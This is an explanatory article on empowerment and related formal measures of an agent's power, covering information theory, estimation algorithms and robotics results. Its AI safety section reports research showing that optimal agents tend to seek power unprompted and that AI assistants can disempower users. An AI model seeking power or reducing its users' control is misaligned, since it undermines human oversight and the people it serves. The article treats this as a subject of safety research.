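# Empowerment and Other Formal Measures of an Agent's Power

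## What does it mean to measure an agent's power, and why was it tried?

In artificial intelligence and the study of animal behaviour, a formal measure of power is a number that expresses how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Researchers compute the number from a model of the agent's surroundings and available actions. The best-known measure, empowerment, dates from 2005 and measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what it later observes. Other measures average how well the agent could do at many possible goals, or count the situations it can reach.

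One person is locked in a small room, and another is in an identical room but has the key. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses almost the same example to explain empowerment. The agent with the key has higher empowerment because within a few steps it can get out and affect the world outside. Both people may be reading on the bed, and neither has to want to leave, so no record of their behaviour will show the difference in what they could do.

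Suppose the room has 4 places to be, and the key adds 12 more along the corridor and in the yard, all within ten minutes' walk. Ten minutes from now, the prisoner could be in any of 4 positions and the key-holder in any of 16. Much of the field is an argument about whether to count these positions, take the logarithm of their number or weight them by what they might be worth, and about how to count them when the lock sometimes jams.

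### States, actions and rewards

Most of these calculations start from a Markov decision process, which models a world as states, actions, and probabilities of moving from state to state, usually with a reward. For a lamp with a push switch, the states are "lamp on" and "lamp off", and the actions are pressing the switch and leaving it alone. A working switch changes the lamp's state at every press, while a worn one might do so nine times in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the lamp came to be on.

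A reward is a number the agent receives as it goes along, such as one point for every minute of light. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. "Press if the lamp is off, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin and press on heads", though it earns fewer points. Removing the reward still leaves a full description of what the agent can do, so a measure of power doesn't need a task.

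Two more numbers determine how much the future counts. The discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step it is delayed. At 0.9, a lamp that comes on now and stays on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, and one that comes on a minute later is worth 9. The horizon is how many steps ahead the calculation runs. If a lamp lights two minutes after the switch is pressed, the switch appears to do nothing with a horizon of one minute but gives full control with a horizon of two. Similarly, if the door is a minute's walk from the bed, the key makes no difference between the two people when the horizon is thirty seconds.

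### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Sixteen equally likely positions have 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one.

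Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable, X, by observing another, Y. It equals the entropy of X minus the entropy left once you know Y: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose someone in the next room tosses a fair coin and sets a switch up for heads and down for tails, and you can see only the lamp it controls. If the wiring works, the lamp shows you the switch's position, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. If the lamp is in the wrong state one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

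This figure depends on the habits of whoever uses the switch as well as on the wiring. If someone puts the switch up nine times in ten, the figure is only 0.47 bits, even when the wiring works perfectly. Channel capacity removes the effect of habits by taking the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input, C = max I(X;Y). For a working switch it is 1 bit, whoever uses it. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 to find the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

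The two quantities can differ widely. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) imagined an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks among them evenly, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, close to the zero it would be if every action had the same effect. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes and could produce each equally often by taking the odd action half the time.

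Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out in *Empowerment* (2005) that capacity also has a direction. Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamp's state gives as much information about the switch as the switch's state gives about the lamp. Capacity assumes that someone is free to set the switch, and can therefore represent causal control, which mutual information alone cannot.

### Three families of measure

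One family of measures is based on how much information flows from an agent's actions to its future. The main one is empowerment, the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its later states or sensor readings. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to results the agent can tell apart.

Another family of measures takes many reward functions, works out the best the agent could do under each, and averages the results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER, a normalised average of this kind. This definition fits the paper's remark that a physically restrained person has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

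A third family of measures scores whether an agent can reach each state or goal, how likely it is to do so, or how soon it can. Heitzig and Potham (2026), for example, build their measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* from the discounted probability that a person would reach each possible goal if they pursued it.

In the simplest version of the average-value measure, each position in the locked-room example gets a random worth between 0 and 1, and each person walks to the best position they can reach and stays there. If a person can reach n positions, the expected worth of the best one is n/(n + 1).

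| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Positions within reach | 4 | 16 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Average best value | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The key-holder scores higher in every row, but the key multiplies the count by four, doubles the bits, and raises the average value by less than a fifth. The size of the gap hardly matters for ranking two rooms, but if an engineer wants to trade power off against something else, how much they would give up for the key depends on which row they use.

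### A drive that needs no task

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 in two papers in the field of artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer models. They objected that designers of adaptive systems had to write and adjust a new utility function for every system and every task. Nature has one general mechanism, homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar steady, but each species had to evolve its own list of quantities to regulate. An individual animal also learns little from natural selection, since much of the feedback is death.

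Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for something that an organism could work out from its immediate surroundings and that would apply to any body in any niche. They noticed that many specific goods all provide options. Money lets a person do more things, and high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. In the board game Othello, players do better, other things being equal, when they have more available moves, known as mobility. Counting moves doesn't work in general, because many actions may have the same result and a single action may have several possible results. Channel capacity handles both complications, and it led the researchers to a rule of thumb: all else being equal, keep your options open.

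Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, trace this idea to Oesterreich, who argued in 1979 that agents should act so that their actions have perceivably different outcomes, and to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, whose maxim was to always act so as to increase the number of choices. They also cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people suffer when their actions seem to have random effects or none. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites later experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

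The 2005 papers offered a form of intrinsic motivation, meaning a reward that an agent computes for itself, with no task set from outside. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) distinguish it from curiosity, the more familiar kind. A curious agent looks for what it cannot yet predict, while an agent driven by empowerment will stay where it has many options, even if it knows little about the rest of the world. The survey also separates three hypotheses that had been conflated: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, that evolution increases empowerment, and that this drive gives artificial agents behaviour useful for many different goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani did not think the evidence conclusive for any of them.

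Robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, mostly pursued the last hypothesis. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied empowerment to a Sony AIBO robot and to a standard control problem, a pole hinged on a moving cart, without specifying that the pole should stay up. Jung and colleagues then extended the measure to continuous states. Deep-learning methods for estimating it followed in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but they worked only in fairly simple settings. In October 2026, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues) reported agents that maximised empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, where they gathered resources, made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared. In the same month, *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues) proved part of the old hypothesis about useful behaviour. When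 states are discrete and no kind of reward is favoured in advance, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a new task, though this guarantee can fail when states are continuous.

### Less power for machines, more for people

AI safety researchers worried instead about agents putting themselves in a position to do harm, as a cleaning robot does when it carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising empowerment, which others had rewarded, but they also gave reasons why this would not quite work. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, because it only offers a choice between two actions.

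Researchers on this side also built their own measures. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind penalised an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been had it done nothing. From 2019, Turner and co-workers replaced states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalised changes in how well the agent could do at each. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first posted in December 2019, gave a reason for such penalties. It showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, so an agent may seek power even when nobody has told it to. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the auxiliary-reward penalty but adjusts its weight during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often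 the agent breaks its limits.

The opposite use began in 2017, when Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should look after the empowerment of the human beside it instead of following written rules of conduct. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extended the idea to whole populations, giving extra weight to people with little power. They dropped channel capacity because a number of bits doesn't translate clearly into goals a person could attain. Researchers had also begun to look for the loss of human power in practice, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presented what it describes as the first large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower their users.

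An engineer can use the same formula to limit a machine's power or, with the sign reversed, to protect a person's. The dangerous error is a score that is too low for the machine, as with the button and the million houses, or too high for the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximising a user's empowerment can prefer an interface with a great many controls for things no one wants, even when another interface would let the user attain every goal they might have. The paper studies empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure and a third quantity that it introduces, and does not claim that any of them is by itself a safe objective for an AI system.

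## How does empowerment measure control in bits?

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's surroundings as a communication line. A sequence of actions goes in at one end, and n steps later a sensor reading comes out at the other. The capacity of this line is the agent's n-step empowerment:

𝔈ₙ(x) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | x)

Here x is the present state of the world and n is the horizon. Aⁿ stands for the n actions the agent takes, one after another, and Sₙ for what its sensors show straight after the last of them. The probability of choosing a particular sequence is p(aⁿ), and the maximum runs over every way of spreading probability among the sequences. I is the mutual information between sequence and reading, in bits. Written out in full, it is

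I = Σ p(aⁿ) Σ p(s | aⁿ, x) log₂ [ p(s | aⁿ, x) / p(s | x) ],

where the first sum runs over sequences and the second over readings. The world enters only through p(s | aⁿ, x), the probability of reading s after that sequence, which stays fixed while the choice of actions varies. The ratio compares this with p(s | x), the probability of the same reading for someone who doesn't know which sequence the agent picked. If the two are always equal, every logarithm is 0 and so is the empowerment.

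These probabilities have to describe what would happen if the agent set its actions regardless of its habits. Umbrellas go with wet streets because people carry them under dark skies, but carrying one on a clear day won't bring rain. Klyubin and colleagues therefore cut the link from sensors to actions in their model and imagine an agent with "free will" that can carry out any sequence of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani add that ordinary records of actions and sensor readings are enough only if they rule out a common cause and any influence of the readings on the actions.

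Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about the present state. Suppose pressing a switch toggles a lamp. An agent that knows whether the lamp is on has 1 bit of empowerment, because it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off by pressing the switch or leaving it alone. If the agent has no idea whether the lamp is on, either action leaves the lamp on half the time, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Capdepuy (2010) showed in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that knowing more about the state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

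An average over states can hide large differences between them. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* describes a model of interacting spins, each of which points up or down and can flip or stay as it is. A spin has 1 bit of empowerment when more of its neighbours point one way than the other, and 0 when they are evenly split. If they were evenly split a quarter of the time, its average empowerment would be 0.75 bits.

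### Three channels by hand

A robot stands where three short corridors meet. It can enter any of them or wait, and each action reliably puts it in a different place. If it chooses each action with equal probability, every place has an overall probability of 1/4 and a probability of 1 after the action that leads there, so each logarithm is log₂ 4 and the information is 2 bits. This is the maximum, because uneven choices give less. For example, a robot that waits half the time, goes left a quarter of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two corridors gets 1.75 bits.

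If two actions have outcomes that swap one time in ten, choosing each action half the time gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. This is the maximum, because the two actions are symmetric. Choosing one of them nine times in ten gives only 0.21 bits. Empowerment falls to 0 if the outcomes swap half the time, but returns to 1 bit if they swap every time, since a switch with reversed labels still fully controls the lamp.

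The 100-action example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, in which 99 actions have the same effect, shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum over action distributions. Choosing every action with equal probability gives only about 0.08 of the 1 bit available. The agent gets the full bit by taking the one different action half the time, however it divides the other half among the 99 duplicates. Jung and colleagues argue that a body without a controller has no default distribution of actions, and that the obvious substitute, a uniform distribution, is misleading when many actions do the same thing.

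Duplicates also accumulate as the horizon grows, even with only two actions. Jung and colleagues analyzed a three-state world with one absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. From one of the other states, the two actions have different results, so both methods give 1 bit at a horizon of one step. At five steps, most of the 32 action sequences end in the absorbing state. An even choice among them gives about 0.19 bits, but the capacity is still 1 bit because the agent can still choose whether to end up there.

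### Reachable outcomes, hidden effects and noise

In a deterministic world, a sequence of actions fixes the reading. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the reading, which is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps, there are 3,125 possible action sequences but only 61 reachable cells, so empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby puts a few cells out of reach and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome, and empowerment rises to as much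 as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations.

When Klyubin and colleagues left the box's position out of the sensor reading, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could push the box exactly as before. They intended this result, because they define what an agent does purely by what it perceives. They compare effects the agent doesn't perceive to the firing of a neuron that a surgeon can observe but you never notice. This definition keeps the calculation within the agent's own experience, but the choice of sensor can change the score, and a low score doesn't show that an agent has little effect on the world.

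Randomness alone gives you no empowerment. Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, whatever buttons you press. The picture has 10 bits of entropy, but your empowerment over it is 0. If one button blanks the screen, you have 1 bit of empowerment, because you can choose between a blank screen and a random picture but can't control which picture appears.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

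When outcomes are uncertain and the actions aren't symmetric, the best distribution over actions is rarely obvious. The usual way to find it is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. Suppose a lamp is off and has a worn switch. Pressing the switch lights the lamp half the time, and leaving it alone never does.

1. Start with an even choice, 0.5 for pressing and 0.5 for leaving. Overall, the lamp lights with probability 0.25.
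2. For each action a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ], which measures how far its results differ from the overall mixture. Pressing scores 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.21. Leaving scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42.
3. Average these scores, weighted by the current probabilities. This gives 0.31 bits, the first estimate of the capacity.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Pressing falls from 0.5 to 0.464.
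5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

| Round | Probability of pressing | Score for pressing | Score for leaving | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Pressing loses probability because half the time it has the same result as doing nothing. The probabilities stop changing once both actions have the same score. Every action needs a starting probability above 0, since the updates multiply the probabilities and a 0 would stay 0.

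On the 100-action example, the algorithm needs only one update. It multiplies the odd action's initial probability, 0.01, by 100 and divides the duplicates' combined initial probability, 0.99, by 0.99. Both results are 1, so after rescaling, each outcome has probability one half.

Empowerment is hard to compute mainly because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give almost 10 million sequences, each of which needs its own probability and score, so empowerment has to be approximated in large worlds.

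### Scripts and policies

All these calculations are open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without adjusting it. This simplifies the mathematics because the sequence can be treated as a single action. In 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani expected that letting the agent react along the way would make little difference in most scenarios.

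Looking before acting can give an agent more control, though. Suppose a passer-by leaves a lamp on or off at random, and the agent then has one chance to press a working switch that toggles it. If the agent chooses without looking, the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not it presses, so open-loop empowerment is 0. If it looks first, it can press only when the lamp is off or only when the lamp is on, so it can choose the final state with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

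Reactions bring a difficulty of their own, because information now flows both ways. Imagine someone who raises a hand one minute after seeing a randomly flickering lamp light up. The hand and the lamp share information, but the hand controls nothing. James Massey's directed information, introduced in 1990, separates the two directions:

I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, the sum adds only what the actions so far reveal about the new reading beyond what the earlier readings already revealed. For the hand and the lamp over two steps, the mutual information is 1 bit, and the directed information is 0 from hand to lamp and 1 bit from lamp to hand. The directed information in the two directions always adds up to the mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends this law to arbitrary time intervals. It uses the directed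 information towards the agent to define the agent's plasticity, its capacity to be shaped by what it observes, and proves that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension.

Capdepuy used directed information to define closed-loop empowerment, which takes the maximum over policies that react to what happens. It is never lower than open-loop empowerment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note for a version that scores the whole trajectory. Part of the increase may come from scoring the whole trajectory instead of just its end. In the passer-by example, anyone who saw the lamp before and after could work out whether the agent had pressed the switch, so even a script carries 1 bit into the full record.

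In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) keep the final state as the outcome and maximise the mutual information between it and the whole history of actions and states that led to it. They compute this quantity, process empowerment, with an alternating version of Blahut–Arimoto that adjusts a separate policy for each time step. In a deterministic world, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can predict every state from its own actions gains no information by observing those states.

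The main test was a narrow bridge on a grid, with water on both sides and a large open area at the far end. Wind sometimes pushed the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling in the water left it with no empowerment. Open-loop empowerment dropped towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences ended in the water, so an agent that moved towards higher values would have stayed on the near side. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. Averaged over the grid, both measures fell as the wind grew stronger, but the gap between them widened.

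Process empowerment is flawed as a measure of control because it can be positive even when the agent has no influence. If the switch in the passer-by example is disconnected, the lamp stays as the passer-by left it. The agent can't affect the lamp, but the lamp's middle state predicts its final state perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit. Directed information from the actions to the lamp is 0. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their objective includes the influence of noise. They describe a version that would count only the effect of the actions, but they have no equally convenient algorithm for it.

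### What an agent could do and what it does

Capacity describes the most control an agent could exercise, which may be far more than it ever exercises. Capdepuy distinguished this potential empowerment from what a particular behaviour achieves, which Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment. They define it for a family of labelled policies called skills. The agent draws a label Z at random, follows that skill from its starting state s₀, and stops in a state S₊ after a random time whose distribution depends on the discount factor. Effective empowerment is I(Z; S₊ | s₀), and potential empowerment is the largest value that any family of skills could reach.

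In a simple version, the robot is back at the junction and each skill lasts one step. Four skills that lead to the four different places give 2 bits. If two of the skills go left after training, effective empowerment is 1.5 bits, and if all four go left, it is 0. The potential is 2 bits in all three cases. Drawing the labels evenly loses nothing as long as there are enough of them. For example, an agent can press the worn switch 40% of the time by assigning 40% of its labels to pressing.

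Maximising potential empowerment leads to quite different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues picture a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If its reward is potential empowerment, it climbs to the top, where every way down is open to it, and stays there. If its reward is effective empowerment, it learns skills that take it down the hill by different routes.

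The distribution that achieves capacity is therefore a poor guide to what an empowerment-seeking agent will do. Such an agent typically predicts the state each action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest result. It does not carry out the action sequences used in the calculation. With a horizon of one step, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment at the dead end of a corridor, where it can only wait or go back, and 2 bits at the junction, so it goes to the junction and waits there. The distribution that achieves those 2 bits would send it into a corridor three times out of four. This would suit a robot meant to send messages through its movements, but it would take an empowerment-seeking robot away from the junction, where its empowerment is high.

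The same caution applies when a machine calculates a person's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the maximising policy is used only to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. Someone who takes the left-hand corridor every morning still has 2 bits of empowerment at the junction.

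## How can empowerment be estimated in large or continuous worlds?

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm soon becomes too slow as the number of action sequences grows. It compares each sequence's results with those of all the others, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of sequences. The pendulum test in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* used five possible actions over three steps, which gives 125 sequences. With 200 samples per sequence, scoring one state took about 3 million probability calculations. Five steps would have taken about 2 billion.

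The number of states can also be very large. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ values, a number with 121 digits. The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, and the maximisation must be repeated for every state it might visit because each state has its own best distribution over actions.

In a continuous world without randomness, even slightly different actions lead to different states, so almost every action sequence produces a separate outcome and empowerment is at its maximum nearly everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise, which works like a limit on sensor resolution. A robot that can stop anywhere on a one-metre track has 6.6 bits of empowerment if its sensor resolves centimetres and 10 bits if it resolves millimetres. Too little noise makes every state appear to have maximum empowerment, while too much makes all actions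 look alike. Jung and colleagues found the right amount for each task by trial and error.

Jung and colleagues handled unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, a regression method that gives each prediction an error bar. To predict several steps ahead, they fed the average prediction for one step into the next and ignored its uncertainty. This understates how widely outcomes spread, so the outcomes of different action sequences overlap less than they should and empowerment tends to come out too high. They considered the error negligible over three to five steps. Using too few samples caused a more visible mistake in a test with known dynamics. The controller balanced a simulated bicycle that was tipping one way but dropped it when it tipped equally fast the other way. With more samples, it balanced the bicycle in both cases.

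### Working back from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem round. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to work out from the start and end states which action sequence the agent had taken. The method rests on writing the mutual information as

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s),

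where s is the starting state, A the action sequence and S′ the final state. The last term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the outcome is known. It depends on the true probabilities p(a | s′, s), which are unknown, so the decoder supplies its own estimates q(a | s′, s). The average of log₂(p/q), taken under the true probabilities, is never negative. Using q in place of p can therefore only make the remaining uncertainty look larger, which gives the Barber–Agakov lower bound:

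I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)].

The shortfall equals the average of log₂(p/q), which is zero when the decoder is perfect. The agent can estimate the right-hand side without knowing the probability of any outcome. It only has to act, record what happened and average the decoder's scores.

At the junction with four actions and four distinct results, H(A | s) is 2 bits if the agent picks each action with equal probability. A perfect decoder assigns the correct action a probability of 1, so the bound is 2 bits. A decoder that assigns it 0.7 gives a bound of 2 + log₂ 0.7, or 1.49 bits. An untrained decoder that assigns each action 0.25 gives a bound of 0, and one that assigns the correct action only 0.1 gives −1.3 bits.

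Such errors can put states in the wrong order. Suppose the robot is choosing between this junction and one with three distinct results, which has 1.58 bits. If the decoder is perfect at the smaller junction but only reaches 0.7 at the larger one, the estimates are 1.58 and 1.49 bits, and the robot picks the junction with less empowerment. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, but to compare two states you also need to know that the bounds are about equally tight.

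Mohamed and Rezende alternated between training the decoder and training the distribution over action sequences, which shifts towards sequences that the decoder can recover. They also trained a network output to predict empowerment from the state, so estimating it in a new state takes one pass through the network instead of a new maximisation. The computation grows in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially.

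In small grid worlds with at most 400 states, estimates made from 20-by-20-pixel images were compared with exact values. In a world of two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, and the estimated and exact values peaked in the same places. For an agent that only moves towards higher empowerment, the locations of the peaks matter more than the exact values.

This accuracy did not carry over to harder worlds. Ji and colleagues tried the method on a simulated four-legged robot in an arena, where empowerment should be highest away from the walls. Training was unstable and the robot barely moved.

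### Gaussian shortcuts

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) reduces the computation needed by assuming that outcomes follow bell curves. Neural networks give the mean and spread of the next state after each action. The method then approximates the mixture of outcomes over all actions by a single bell curve, so that a formula can replace sampling. The paper tests this only on a pendulum with known dynamics, where empowerment was highest when the pendulum was upright and still.

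Using a single bell curve can make the estimate too high. Suppose half of an agent's actions move it one metre to the left and the other half move it one metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The true information is 1 bit. A single bell curve fitted to both landing places puts most of its weight on the empty ground between them, so it makes each landing seem much less likely than it is, and the formula gives 3.3 bits.

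*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) returns to a lower bound on empowerment. Its method learns the dynamics from raw data and trains networks to compute the bound quickly enough for real-time control.

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) assumed that outcomes depend linearly on actions in a learned representation of the world instead of the raw state. At each state, a network produces a matrix that converts an action sequence into a predicted final state. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent directions and gives how strongly the agent can push the outcome along each one. A line search then finds the best way to divide a fixed total action strength among these directions (water-filling), and the capacity is calculated directly from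 the result.

This avoids a search over sequences, but the estimate depends on how well a linear map with Gaussian noise fits the learned representation. Ji and colleagues also note that the training data must cover enough action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. In their arena with a ball, agents trained this way didn't reliably approach the ball. When an agent did reach the ball, it kicked it into the corner, where there was little more the agent could do with it.

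### Matching behaviours to outcomes

Contrastive estimation replaces the decoder with a matching test. Take one behaviour, the outcome it produced, and several outcomes from elsewhere in the data. A classifier gives each possible pairing a score f, and training raises the score of the true pair relative to the others. With B candidates in all, a common form of the bound, known as InfoNCE, is

I ≥ log₂ B + E[log₂ (e^f(true pair) / Σ e^f(all candidates))].

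The fraction is the probability the classifier gives to the correct outcome. With 8 candidates, a classifier that always gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 establishes a lower bound of 3 bits, one that always gives it 0.5 establishes 2 bits, and one that guesses at random establishes 0. The method suits images and text because the classifier only has to pick the correct outcome from the candidates, without modeling how likely each outcome is to occur.

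The bound can't exceed log₂ B, where B is the number of candidates in the batch. With 8 candidates, the estimate is at most 3 bits whether a state's empowerment is 4 bits or 10, and only a larger batch can raise that limit.

In their Skills Estimate Empowerment algorithm, Ji and colleagues use a similar classifier to recognise which skill the agent was following from the states it moved between. The result can differ from potential empowerment because the classifier may be imperfect and the skills may not cover everything the agent could do. High scores can also be misleading. When the outcome included all 42 variables describing the four-legged robot and the ball, one version of the classifier overfitted to tiny perturbations, so the measured information was high even though the robot did nothing meaningful.

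### Estimating from recorded data

All these methods work best when the agent can try things and correct its mistakes. Robotics laboratories often have large collections of old recordings instead, which show only what the earlier operators did. If everyone who reached a certain door walked through it, the data contain no example of turning back, even though an agent could. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presented the first method for estimating potential empowerment from such data alone.

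The method learns 50 skills together with the future each would lead to. This future takes the form of an occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a skill would spend in each state. For skill z, starting in state s with action a, it satisfies

p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ)·1[s₊ = s] + γ·E[p_z(s₊ | s′)],

where γ is the discount factor, s₊ a future state and s′ the next state. The bracket is 1 if the future state is the present one and 0 otherwise. Imagine a skill that goes from A to B to C and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.9. From B, the shares are 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C. From A, they are 0.1 for A itself, plus 0.9 times the shares from B, which makes 0.09 for B and 0.81 for C.

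Temporal-difference learning fits these shares by adjusting the prediction at each state to agree with the one at the next. It needs only single recorded steps, so it can learn about the journey from A to C from one recording of A to B and another of B to C. Garg and colleagues add a separate training term for the case where the future state is the present one, because a state picked at random from continuous data almost never matches the present state. They also represent each occupancy as a bell curve in a learned space, which makes it easy to sample.

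The skills train on the same recordings. For each skill, the algorithm estimates how effective empowerment at a state would change if that skill alone took a different action there, and it favours actions that make the skills' futures easier to tell apart. A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, since predictions far from the data are unreliable. After training, the effective empowerment of the learned skills,

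Ê(s) = (1/K) Σ_z E[log (p_z(s₊ | s) / p̄(s₊ | s))],

serves as the estimate of potential empowerment. K is the number of skills, and p̄ is the average of their occupancies.

Without noise, this quantity would saturate at γ log K, where K is the number of skills and γ is the discount factor. For example, if two skills lead to different places and γ is 0.9, the sampled future state is the present one a tenth of the time, which reveals nothing about the skill. Otherwise it identifies the skill completely, so the information is 0.9 bits, even if the two paths run a millimetre apart. With the 50 skills and discount factor of 0.99 that Garg and colleagues used, the maximum is 5.6 bits, and a state could reach it with 50 nearly identical paths.

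They therefore fix the randomness of the policy. Each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, is a learned average plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise spreads each skill's future over a neighbourhood, so close paths overlap and score lower than distant ones. Fixing the noise prevents training from removing it. In one maze, though, the estimate hardly changed when the noise ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. The bell curves in the learned space have a fixed width, which probably causes some of the blurring.

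Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that must reach given goals. They could not compute exact values, so they judged the maps of estimated empowerment by eye. Empowerment peaked around the ball in the soccer arena and at the two corridor junctions of a maze, and it fell sharply at the entrances of teleporters with random exits. Four earlier methods, adapted to recorded data, did worse. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another gave virtually unbounded values, a third failed, and the best showed only the coarse pattern.

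A second test used the frozen estimate as an exploration bonus on four tasks with 8 to 41 goals each, with five training runs per setting. The bonus rewarded the highest empowerment the agent reached anywhere on a trajectory, so leaving a high-empowerment state did not reduce it.

| Task | Recorded datasets | Bonus beat the same agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 2 | 2 |
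| Four-legged robot in a maze | 3 | 2 |
| Maze with teleporters | 2 | 1 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 2 | 0 |

On the other four datasets, performance was about the same. Garg and colleagues tuned the strength of the bonus for each dataset and reported the best setting, which somewhat favours the bonus. On the ball task, the bonus brought no gain even though the map looked convincing.

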